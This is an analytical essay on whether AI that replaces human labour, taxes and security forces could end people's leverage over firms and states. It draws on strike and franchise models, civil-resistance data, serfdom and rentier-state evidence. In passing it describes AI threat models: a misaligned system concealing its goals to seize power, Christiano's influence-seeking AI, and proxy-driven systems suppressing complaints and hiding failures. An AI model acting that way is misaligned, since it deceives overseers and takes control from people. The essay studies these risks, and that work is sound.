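# Loss of human economic and political leverage as a route to disempowerment by AI

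## The argument, the texts compared and the test applied to them

Loss of leverage is one of several ways people could end up with little influence over their own future, according to researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence. Leverage here means the power to get something from an institution because you could withhold something it needs. Nurses have leverage over a hospital that cannot open its wards without them, and taxpayers have some over a government that cannot pay its soldiers without their money. In 2025 several writers argued that firms and states serve people largely because of this dependence, and that AI able to take over people's work would end it. They warned of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover.

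The argument has four links:

1. Institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. That need makes them serve people.
3. AI removes the need.
4. Institutions then stop serving people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, present the argument about leverage as part of a longer chain of six claims. They start from the observation that economies and governments broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. They attribute much of this to the fact that these systems rely on human labour and thinking, and infer that people would have less influence if the systems relied on them less. Their other claims go beyond leverage: AI may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, trouble in one system can spread to another, and humanity could end up unable to command resources or even feed itself.

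Drago and Laine (2025) argue more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors, meaning large organisations such as states and corporations, care about you because you bring in taxes or profits and because you affect whether they keep power, through your vote or a credible threat to the regime. Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI supplies the income that people used to supply.

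The argument depends on labour-replacing AI, which does a job in place of a person rather than making the person more productive. Drago and Laine illustrate the difference with an employer who bought laptops for the staff in the 2000s and still needed analysts to use them. They then imagine the same employer in 2030, with a system that does any junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. Their full argument makes the strong assumption that human work has lost all but trivial market value across the vast majority of tasks that now earn a wage. Kulveit and colleagues assume less. They claim only that people's influence falls as reliance on them falls, so on their account disempowerment could begin well before machines can do everything.

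Even if institutions serve people because they need them, it doesn't follow that they will stop once the need has gone. Law, habit, elections or decency might keep them doing so. The conclusion requires need to be the main reason institutions serve people, a claim Kulveit and colleagues make more strongly than Drago and Laine. Kulveit and colleagues write that the alignment of society with human interests has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". Drago and Laine list three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, growing wealth and technology, and the incentives of states to foster freedom, prosperity and education. They expect AI to help with wealth, have some complicated effect on morals, and break the incentives. They think incentives shape societies in the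 long run without strictly determining them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much incentives have mattered historically.

"Stop serving people" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper. "People" can also be read in two ways, and the four links fit both. Drago and Laine mostly have in mind ordinary people losing out to organisations that other humans still run, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that nobody is left in charge and humans generally lose power to AI systems.

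### Companies and states

In the economic version of the argument, people matter to markets as both workers and customers, and each role supports the other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and that payments for labour have stayed near 60% of output for over a century. They give the example of a cup of coffee, which you can reliably buy because farmers, hauliers and baristas gain from supplying you. They gain because you have money, and you have it mainly because you can do useful work for somebody else. If AI takes over the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies lose a reason to make what workers would have bought.

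The political version applies the same reasoning to states and rulers. A state needs revenue, soldiers, police officers, clerks and a population that mostly obeys the law without constant policing. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security apparatus, and those agents can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. An automated police force would remove that risk for a ruler. On revenue, both 2025 works draw on the example of the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and taxes its people little.

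One version of the argument could hold without the other. A government might still depend on its voters in a country where companies have stopped hiring, and a dictator with an army of drones might still need human miners and farmers to fund it. The economic version needs evidence about wages and consumer spending, while the political version needs evidence about when rulers have shared power or spent money on the public. Evidence for one version supports the other only indirectly, if at all.

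### Alignment of machines and of institutions

In AI safety, "alignment" usually describes a machine. In one common sense, called intent alignment, an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues extend the word to institutions. In their usage, any system, whether a piece of software or a national economy, is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. An economy can be fairly well aligned in this sense and still be unjust, or fail many of the people in it.

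Kulveit and colleagues then divide the alignment of institutions by its source. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering institutions, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve people because it cannot run without their work and cooperation. They think people underrate the implicit kind because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The two kinds overlap a little. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers, so at least some explicit alignment depends on the implicit kind.

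The difference between machine and institution matters because an AI system can be aligned while the institution using it is not. If every AI system in a bank does exactly what the management asks, each system is aligned with its operator, but the bank may still do less for the town around it than it did when half the town worked there. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows the goals it has been given.

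### Two other ways for AI to go wrong

Most writing on AI catastrophe has concerned a misaligned system that seizes power. Such a system has goals its makers did not intend, conceals them or outmanoeuvres everyone, and gains a decisive advantage over humanity. Making machines obedient would prevent this, but it would not prevent people from losing leverage. It might even speed up that loss, since an obedient machine is a better substitute for an official who might object. Kulveit and colleagues list among the attractions of AI for governments that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

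The other possibility is that AI systems pursue a bad measure of what people want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, such as reported crime for actual crime. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints partly by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Its citizens are badly served, but the state may still depend on their taxes and military service. A better measure of safety would help them, but it would not help people whose institutions no longer need them, because a company can track exactly what its owners want even if that doesn't include the public's welfare.

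A single account can combine all of these mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues do this when they add that AI may follow existing bad incentives more strongly than people would.

### The texts

Seven texts matter most for the question of how new the 2025 argument was:

- *What failure looks like* (17 March 2019): Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tells one story in which society slowly loses its way by chasing measurable targets, and another in which influence-seeking AI systems bring about a sudden breakdown.
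- *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES (2020): Andrew Critch and David Krueger ask what existential risks AI development might bring and, in the summary that Kulveit and colleagues give, urge researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting.
- Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on 31 March, describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input.
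- Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Critch's post reminded him to publish, imagines a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society copes more competently than he expects, and things still turn out worse.
- "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" (December 2024): Rudolf Laine argues that labour-replacing AI will let money buy results more easily than ever while people's own work gives them less and less power. The essay has a later version as the third chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*.
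- *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025): Kulveit and five co-authors, Krueger among them, argue that step-by-step replacement of people in economy, culture and state could permanently disempower humanity.
- *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025): Luke Drago and Laine compare a state living off AI with a state living off oil, and propose ways to keep people economically relevant.

We can't tell from citations alone what the later texts owe to the earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues list both Christiano's 2019 post and ARCHES as related work, but an author can cite a text simply because it describes a slow catastrophe. Christiano himself says that none of the concerns in his post are novel.

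Readers have also mistaken one mechanism for another in these stories. In the comments under the 2019 post, Carl Shulman complained that its phrasing had led people, including a journalist at *Vox*, to imagine that no robot armies ever seize control. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and explained that robot armies are important in his second story, while in the first the only problem is specifying goals. A reader who already has the leverage argument in mind can easily make a similar mistake and find that argument where Christiano never made it.

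### The test

A text can stand in three relations to the leverage argument. It is explicit if its author writes that institutions stop serving people because they no longer need them. It is implicit if the events require that link but the author never states it. The link is absent if the story would run the same way with institutions still needing people. (These labels grade texts, and have nothing to do with the explicit and implicit alignment of institutions.)

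An invented two-sentence story shows the difference between an implicit and an explicit link. *A mining company ran a free clinic to keep its miners fit for work. After it sent robots down the mine, it closed the clinic.* The link is implicit because the story depends on the company's lost need for miners without mentioning it. If the company still needed human miners underground, closing the clinic would reduce its output, and the ending would no longer make sense. The link would be explicit if the second sentence ended with "because it had no more use for healthy miners".

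The second sentence could instead read: *The company put software in charge of the clinic with orders to reduce recorded illness, and the software stopped recording illness.* The miners are as badly off as before, and a machine has again taken over human work. But the company still needs the miners, many of whom fail to turn up, so the link between lost leverage and harm is absent.

The test is whether the institution lost a reason to look after people when the machines arrived. Automation alone is therefore not enough to meet it, since nearly every story about advanced AI contains some. Loss of control is not enough either, because people can lose control when they no longer understand what the machines are doing, or when someone has deceived them, even though the institution still needs their labour.

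The supposition that institutions still need people can be hard to apply to a story where AI outperforms humans at everything, because the capability that drives the plot also makes people dispensable. The fairest way to apply it is to leave the AI as the author describes it and add one thing that only people can supply, such as labour at power stations that the law requires humans to staff. The story needed the link if people could then bargain their way to safety by threatening to withhold what they supply, but not if they would still be deceived or overpowered. Readers may still disagree about some cases, and a grade of "implicit" is less certain than one of "explicit", which a quotation can support.

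The economic and political versions of the argument need separate grades, because an author may say plainly that companies no longer need people without discussing whether rulers do. A text with several stories, such as Christiano's 2019 post, needs a grade for each story.

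## How being needed gives people bargaining power

The leverage argument starts from the claims that institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that they serve people because of this need. Kulveit and colleagues make a chain of six claims that depends mostly on this need, which they treat as the source of implicit alignment in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people sometimes steer companies on purpose, by boycotting them or refusing to work in certain industries, but most economic activity follows from everyday choices about buying and working that nobody makes with the economy in mind. In culture, ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. States have needed people as workers,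 taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

Only some of the influence people get from being needed is bargaining power. Nobody negotiates with a custom, and a government that lets its farmers starve will run short of food even if the farmers never make a demand. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed terrible abuses while relying on people, but add that this reliance still left people some influence and that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This kind of dependence limits how badly an institution can treat its people as a whole. Leverage is the further power to get more than that minimum by threatening to withhold something.

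Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly (1990) for the view that states' reliance on citizens for labour, taxes and military service was a key reason governments became more inclusive and responsive. A ruler who needs a motivated army drawn from the general population, for example, has a reason to extend political rights. They also cite Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) for the point that even basic state functions, such as keeping order and collecting taxes, depend on most people complying voluntarily, because no government can force everybody all the time.

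Tilly's history only partly supports this argument, because he also described states that raised armies and revenue mainly by coercion, with Russia as a leading example. Rulers who relied on people had to deal with them somehow, but that reliance alone doesn't explain why some rulers granted rights and others used force.

### A ruler facing a strike

Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year, of which 80 depends on people's work. Half the workers threaten to strike unless they get something that would cost the ruler 25. The strike would cost the ruler 40, half of the 80. The ruler would have 60 left after refusing and 75 after giving in, and so gives in.

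Now suppose machines take over more of the work, until only 20 of the 100 depends on people. A strike by half the workers reduces the total by 10. Refusing their demands leaves the ruler with 90, while conceding still leaves 75, so this time the ruler refuses.

If *D* is the part of the income that depends on people, the strike costs the ruler *D*/2. The ruler concedes as long as *D*/2 is greater than 25, so *D* must be greater than 50. While *D* falls from 80 to 51, the workers' demand still succeeds in full, so they could not tell from past successes that it will fail completely at 49.

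The drop is this sudden because the demand is all or nothing. If workers could settle for less, they might ask for 24 when *D* is 49 and for 9 when *D* is 20, and their gains would shrink gradually. Wages are easier to divide this way than a right to vote or to form a union, so an abrupt loss seems more plausible for political rights than for pay.

AI might also enlarge the economy while the part that depends on people stays the same size. Suppose total income grows to 1,000 and 80 of that still depends on people. A strike by half of them costs 40, as it did at the start, and the ruler will still pay 25 to avoid it. But if the workers demand a quarter of all income, that now costs 250, and the ruler refuses.

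| Ruler's income | Part that depends on people | Cost of a strike by half | Cost of the demand | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 25 | Concedes |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | Indifferent |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 25 | Refuses |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 25 | Concedes |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 250 | Refuses |

The two bottom rows roughly match what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People can still secure a fixed standard of living, but they can no longer claim a constant share of a growing economy or the influence that might come with that share.

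In the boom, people's share of output falls from 80% to 8%, but a strike still costs the ruler as much income as before. Leverage depends on the loss that the ruler could not make good by other means. People's share of output can also overstate their leverage. Suppose income is again 100, with 80 depending on people, but idle machines could at once replace three quarters of whatever the strikers stopped producing. The strike now costs 10 instead of 40, and the ruler refuses the strikers' demands, even though people were doing most of the work the day before. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that unions could lose leverage merely because AI alternatives exist.

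Labour's share of national output has been suggested as one measure of disempowerment, but if leverage comes from being needed, it would be a poor measure of leverage by itself. A better measure would be how much a group could still harm an institution by stopping work, after the institution had used every available substitute. A few hundred people who run an electricity grid might score very high on that measure while earning a tiny part of national income.

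### The vote and the threat of revolution

The example leaves out what happens after the strike. A ruler who pays strikers can stop once the strike is over, and people who expect this will want a concession that is harder to reverse. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why European elites in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them.

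In their model, a poor majority can always overthrow the rich elite, but a revolution destroys some or all of the country's wealth. In most years it would destroy all of it, so nobody revolts. But each year there is a chance *q* that the damage would be small enough to make revolution attractive, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. In such a year, the elite can tax itself and hand out money, or it can extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes every year. Handouts cost the elite less because it can stop paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this.

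Acemoglu and Robinson work out exactly how much worse the elite's best offer is than democracy. Let *T* be what a poor person gains each year from the highest workable tax, and *β* the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The difference is then

*β*(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − *β*),

which is the value today of all the payments that will not arrive in quiet years. Some made-up numbers help here. Let *T* be 10 and *β* be 0.9. The vote is then worth 100 to a poor person, since it brings 10 every year. The elite's offer is worth 10 now plus 90 times *q*. If dangerous years are rare, with *q* at 0.1, that comes to 19, and if they are common, with *q* at 0.9, it comes to 91. Suppose the same person would gain 50 from a revolution. Payments are enough to prevent one when *q* is above roughly 0.44, and below that only the vote will do.

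A population that can always threaten its rulers is less likely to get the vote, because the rulers' promise to keep paying is believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck well before real democracy. Britain and France had weaker workers' movements and extended the vote earlier.

The result also applies to AI. People who expect to lose their bargaining power are like those with a low *q*, so they have good reason to insist on lasting rights now and little reason to trust an offer of payments. But the model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, and it does not address whether votes would keep their force once people had lost their leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later circulated a correction to the paper, which is worth reading alongside the original for anyone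 relying on its formal results.

History gives the theory decent support. When Earl Grey introduced the British reform bill in 1831, he told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After the resulting act of 1832, only 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million still could not. The next big extension, in 1867, followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's conservatives accepted reform in 1918 amid labour protests that they took for the start of a revolution, and Germany became a democracy in 1919 after its army had collapsed.

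Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for why elites extended the vote. The first is that Enlightenment ideas changed the elite's values, but those ideas had spread across Europe by the early 1800s, and Sweden and Germany still waited about a century. The second is that politicians wanted grateful new voters, but Disraeli's Conservatives lost the election right after the 1867 reform, which increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties where the party was strong. The third is that the middle class brought in the workers as allies against the rich, but Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that the British middle class wanted this. They present all of this as a preliminary assessment, based on historians' accounts of four countries, and say that the American evidence is more mixed. They also concede that changing values mostly explain why British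 women got the vote, since the suffragettes' campaign never seriously threatened revolution.

The main difficulty for the second link is that the poor in this model threaten to take the elite's property, whereas workers with leverage threaten to withhold something the elite needs. A ruler can fear people he does not need. The paper is therefore good evidence that rulers share power under pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure comes from dependence. AI would have to undermine the two threats in different ways, by replacing workers and by making revolt hopeless.

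Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies about two generations later partly as a result. Acemoglu and Robinson stress that both governments handed out land in the late 1940s and early 1950s because they feared communism, including half of all farmland in South Korea. They argue that this made the two countries fairly equal, which reduced unrest and delayed democracy. Both accounts could be partly right, but they differ on whether early concessions promoted democracy or delayed it.

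### Losing the need for workers and the fear of unrest together

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a discussion paper from January 2025, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's account of European elites. He adds that these elites had an economic reason to fear unrest as well as a personal one, because riots and strikes interrupted production. He argues that owners, skilled professionals and workers have depended on one another throughout history, which gave the powerful an interest in public education, public health and reasonable relations with their workforce. If AI and robots did the work, a riot would threaten much less of the elite's income. Surveillance and absorbing virtual worlds could also make people less able or less inclined to riot.

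Carvalho also responds to the objection that companies will always need customers. Today a family that owns a car factory has to sell cars to pay for its food, clothes and cleaners. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household, so that it needs neither workers nor buyers. The economic version of the leverage argument needs this step, because otherwise people might keep leverage as customers after losing it as workers. However, the example assumes that one household could own the land, materials and machines for nearly everything it wants. Carvalho also mentions an elite club whose members trade only with each other, which seems somewhat more plausible.

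Carvalho doubts that decency would keep the powerful generous for long once they no longer needed other people. He thinks shared identity and sympathy grow partly out of daily contact, much of which comes from work. A feudal lord lived among a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed all of them something by custom. An owner served by robots could live entirely apart from other people. This seems plausible, but people also give to strangers they will never meet, and Carvalho doesn't estimate how much of their generosity depends on contact.

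He calls the scenario a tail risk and says he is deliberately tracing a worst case. The paper contains no formal model of it. Its closest historical comparison is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. A milder one is the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, whose skill with the sword lost its value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. The samurai case matches the strike example quite well, since a group lost its standing when somebody else could do its job. But other people replaced the samurai, and they gained military value as the samurai lost it.

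### Soldiers, police and officials who refuse

Soldiers show why share of output is the wrong measure of bargaining power. An army adds little to measured economic output, but a ruler can lose power if the army stands aside for even a few hours.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, two things tie a government to its people. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government can't badly harm the part of the population its security forces come from, because those forces could turn on it. Officials can also refuse, more quietly, because somebody has to interpret and apply every law.

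Automation would weaken both ties and make the security forces more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues expect wider, more accurate surveillance and increasingly capable autonomous military units. They think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone, in which case citizens would lose revolution as a last resort. Rivalry between states would push governments towards such systems even if they did not want to oppress their citizens.

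Some early evidence on the surveillance part comes from Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), cited by Carvalho. They found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology in response to civil unrest, and that the purchases quell it. This technology helps human police do their work, so the finding doesn't show that a government could do without them.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) gives evidence of how much refusal has mattered in the past. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of them attempts to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Where the regime cracked down violently, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Defections by the security forces more than quadrupled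 a campaign's chances of success.

Only that last figure bears on leverage, and it depends on a demanding definition of defection. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when security forces disobeyed orders on a large scale. They counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. The defection figures exclude civil servants who changed sides.

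Stephan and Chenoweth name a bias towards success as the main limitation of their study, because movements that a regime crushed early rarely leave enough of a record to enter such a dataset. They also describe each campaign by its peak year, which makes it hard to tell whether soldiers deserted before or after the government began to lose. Soldiers may desert because the government is already losing, in which case some of the fourfold difference reflects defeats that would have happened anyway. The data also leave out major social and economic campaigns, so they provide evidence about the political version of the leverage argument but very little about companies.

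Chenoweth and Stephan had predicted that nonviolent movements would win over more soldiers, and in the article's abstract they describe armed campaigns as less likely to prompt defections, but their regression found no significant effect of nonviolence on defections. The data therefore suggest that defections help a campaign win, but don't settle what makes soldiers defect. They later expanded the work into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). According to a reader's notes on the book, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns led to defections, and a movement with diverse members is more likely to include people with personal ties to the security forces. If such ties are what matters, automating those forces would be a serious loss for protesters, because drones have no personal ties to them.

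An automated force would still depend on the people who maintain and program it, at least for a time. The power to refuse might therefore pass to a small group of technicians before it disappeared. This would offer some protection, but probably not much, because a ruler can select, watch and reward a hundred engineers much more easily than an army of conscripts.

### Coerced labour

Slaves and serfs were among the most needed workers in history, but they got very little in return. This is a serious problem for the second link, the claim that institutions serve the people they need.

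People can also be coerced because their work is needed. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Evsey Domar, 1970) considers a country with plenty of empty land, where hired workers could leave and farm for themselves. A landowner would have to pay them about as much as they produced, which would leave nothing for him, so he could profit from their work only if somebody stopped them from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. Which two a country ends up with depends on politics, especially on whether the government will enforce bondage. His main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to support the men who served in its army.

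Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) built a more general model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, in which an employer can spend money on force to make a worker accept a bad contract. In this model, scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so the employer gains more by forcing them to work hard. It can also improve their options elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. Coercion rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

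Europe after the Black Death suggests that scarce workers do not always get better treatment. The plague of 1347–1351 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population and made the surviving workers far more valuable. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law, but wages rose anyway, and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by about 1500. In much of eastern Europe, however, lords bound their peasants more tightly over the following centuries. The comparison is imperfect because the eastern change came long after the plague and coincided with a growing trade in grain. To explain the difference, historians have pointed to stronger towns and village communities in the west, which gave peasants places to flee to and a way to act together, but they still argue about how much each factor mattered.

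The objection from serfdom shows that an institution can need people without serving them. Kulveit and colleagues' warning depends more on a different claim, which serfdom doesn't contradict, that institutions don't serve people for long unless they need them. Carvalho describes feudalism as a system of forced labour in which lords still owed their peasants protection, because the lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food. He suggests that even this brutal arrangement might look humane compared with a society whose elite needed nobody.

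Suppose the ruler in the strike example can also send in troops to force everyone back to work, at a cost of *K*. The ruler now concedes only if the demand costs less than both the strike and the troops. Suppose 80 of the income depends on people and they demand 25. If repression costs 50, the ruler still gives in. If it costs 15, the ruler sends the troops and keeps 85. The workers then lack the leverage to win their demand, even though they are as necessary as before.

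*K* is high when workers can escape to a town or a rival employer, and when soldiers may refuse to fire on them. Workers also have to act together, a difficulty that Acemoglu and Robinson set aside by treating the poor as a single player. Workers need enough food or savings to hold out longer than the ruler, and reason to believe the ruler will keep a promise once they go back to work. Without these things, they may get nothing even if they are indispensable.

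AI might therefore end people's leverage while they still did most of the work. Cheap automated policing could do this by bringing *K* below 25 long before *D* fell to 50. Surveillance could also end that leverage by keeping strikers from organising. If only a tenth of the workers managed to walk out, the strike would cost the ruler 8, and the demand for 25 would fail even though 80 of the 100 still depended on people.

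## Tax revenue and the comparison with oil states

A ruler who can break strikes still needs money to pay the people who break them. In most countries that money comes from taxes on what people earn and spend, which gives the government some reason to want them employed and reasonably well off. Kulveit and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as AI does more of the work and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. No government relies on AI profits for its revenue yet, so the closest evidence comes from governments that rely on oil, which political scientists have studied for about fifty years.

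### The theory of the rentier state

In economics, a rent is income beyond what it takes to get something produced. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, most of the other $60 is rent, and whoever owns the oil field can collect it with little help from anyone else.

Economists in the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), a volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Under his definition, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it, while most distribute or use it.

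Leverage depends most on the condition that few people generate the income. Farm exports also bring in foreign money, but farming needs many workers and the proceeds mostly go to private producers. Ross (2001) uses this contrast in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* to explain why the theory should cover oil and metal ores but not crops. A small workforce can still have leverage, though. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and stopped most of the country's exports, and the Shah fell within months.

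Ross also points out that scholars of rentier states often conflate the claim that oil money makes states less democratic with the claim that it makes governments worse at developing their economies. He tests only the claim about democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly relies on that claim too, whereas *The Intelligence Curse* depends more on the claim about development, because it predicts that governments will stop paying for things like schools. Ross's results therefore bear more directly on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

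### How oil money could weaken citizens

The best-known explanation is that a government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. The idea comes from histories of early modern England and France, where demands for representation grew out of monarchs' attempts to raise taxes. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their traditional merchant class. He also cites Laurie Brand on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s increased the pressure for representation. John Waterbury disagreed, because he saw tax revolts in Middle Eastern history but little sign that taxes had ever led to pressure for democracy.

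Governments can also use oil money to buy loyalty. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s, for example, helped to sustain one-party rule. A government may also use the money to crowd out independent businesses and associations that could have organised people against it. Ross calls these explanations, together with the one about taxes, the "rentier effect".

Oil money can also pay for force. In the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, an oil boom let the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Ross adds an explanation from modernisation theory, that oil-based growth may leave fewer people in skilled industrial and service jobs. He takes this from Ronald Inglehart, who argued that such jobs give people specialised skills and so strengthen their bargaining power against elites. This is very close to the leverage argument, but neither of the 2025 works uses it when comparing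 AI with oil.

Only some of these explanations involve lost leverage. Citizens who pay no tax have lost leverage because they have no tax to withhold. If a ruler pays citizens to keep quiet, they must still be able to hurt him somehow, or he would have no reason to pay them. Well-paid guards make repression easier, which lowers *K* in the strike example, even if the ruler needs people's work as much as ever.

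Kulveit and colleagues borrow the explanations about taxes and loyalty almost directly, writing that people engage less in politics when they pay no tax, and that a state with wealth to distribute can keep the loyalty of key groups such as elites and the military. They don't borrow the explanation about repression. Their worry about AI-run police and armies would apply however the government paid for them. They also extend the tax argument to redistribution. If a government taxed AI and shared out the proceeds, people would depend on the state for their income, which would give it economic leverage over them.

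Drago and Laine focus on what rulers choose to provide, rather than on what citizens demand, as Ross does in his explanation about taxes. They argue that a ruler with oil gains little by turning people into productive taxpayers, and so invests only what is needed to extract the oil and get it to port. They accept that some oil rulers buy loyalty with generous welfare, but treat this as an occasional outcome. They expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make it rarer still, because rulers would have less to fear from a revolt. Their argument about repression, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, is more about technology than income.

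### Comparing countries with and without oil

Ross tested the claim about democracy on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. He estimated how a state's score related to its fuel exports five years earlier. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its mineral exports, its income per head, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

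Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in 1995, that amounts to a score roughly 1.5 points lower. Each percentage point from other mineral exports had a slightly larger effect.

Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tended to be more democratic, so oil's net effect on democracy is smaller. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. Fuel exports rise from nothing to about 22.5% of the economy, which lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points. Average income rises by about 29%, which raises the score by 0.24, leaving a net loss of 0.54. The same discovery would lower the score by 0.93 points in a country with an average income of $800, but by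 only 0.16 in one with an average income of $8,000. Ross notes that this fits what happened in Norway, Britain and the United States, where big oil discoveries did no visible harm to democracy.

Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy in his data, and other farm exports had no clear effect. This fits the leverage argument, because farming needs many workers. But farm income also tends to bypass the state, so the result could equally mean that democracy suffers when money goes straight to the government. The oil effect also extended beyond the Arabian Peninsula, although allowing separately for the peninsula's seven states reduced it by about 60%.

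Ross had weaker evidence about how oil causes harm. If low taxes are part of the reason, the oil effect should shrink once taxes are included in the calculation. It shrank by 17%, in a slightly smaller sample of 104 states. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and allowing for military budgets by 6%. But when Ross used the number of soldiers instead of the military budget, the oil effect grew by 7%, which doesn't fit the repression explanation. The effect of taxes also faded if he allowed two or three years for it to appear. He calls these tests suggestive rather than conclusive. The tax explanation, which Kulveit and colleagues borrow, leaves most of the oil effect unexplained, as do the others.

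### Following countries over time

Oil may not be the cause of dictatorship in oil-rich countries. A weak government that never built up other industries could end up both reliant on oil and undemocratic. Ross's controls account for some but not all such differences between countries. A stricter method, country fixed effects, compares each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of any traits that stay constant. Ross also tried this method and reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

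Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They compiled data from 1800 to 2006 and looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income grew, democracy seemed to decline in eight of these countries and increase in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries and used fixed effects, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no "resource curse" in the sense that resource wealth keeps countries authoritarian.

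Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. They pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

Until the 1970s, a handful of large international companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rent from oil in most non-Western oil countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by enriching the state, the harm should appear only after this change, and Andersen and Ross's comparison of how often countries became democratic suggests that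 it did.

| Period and threshold for counting as an oil producer | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, over $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, over $100 of oil per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
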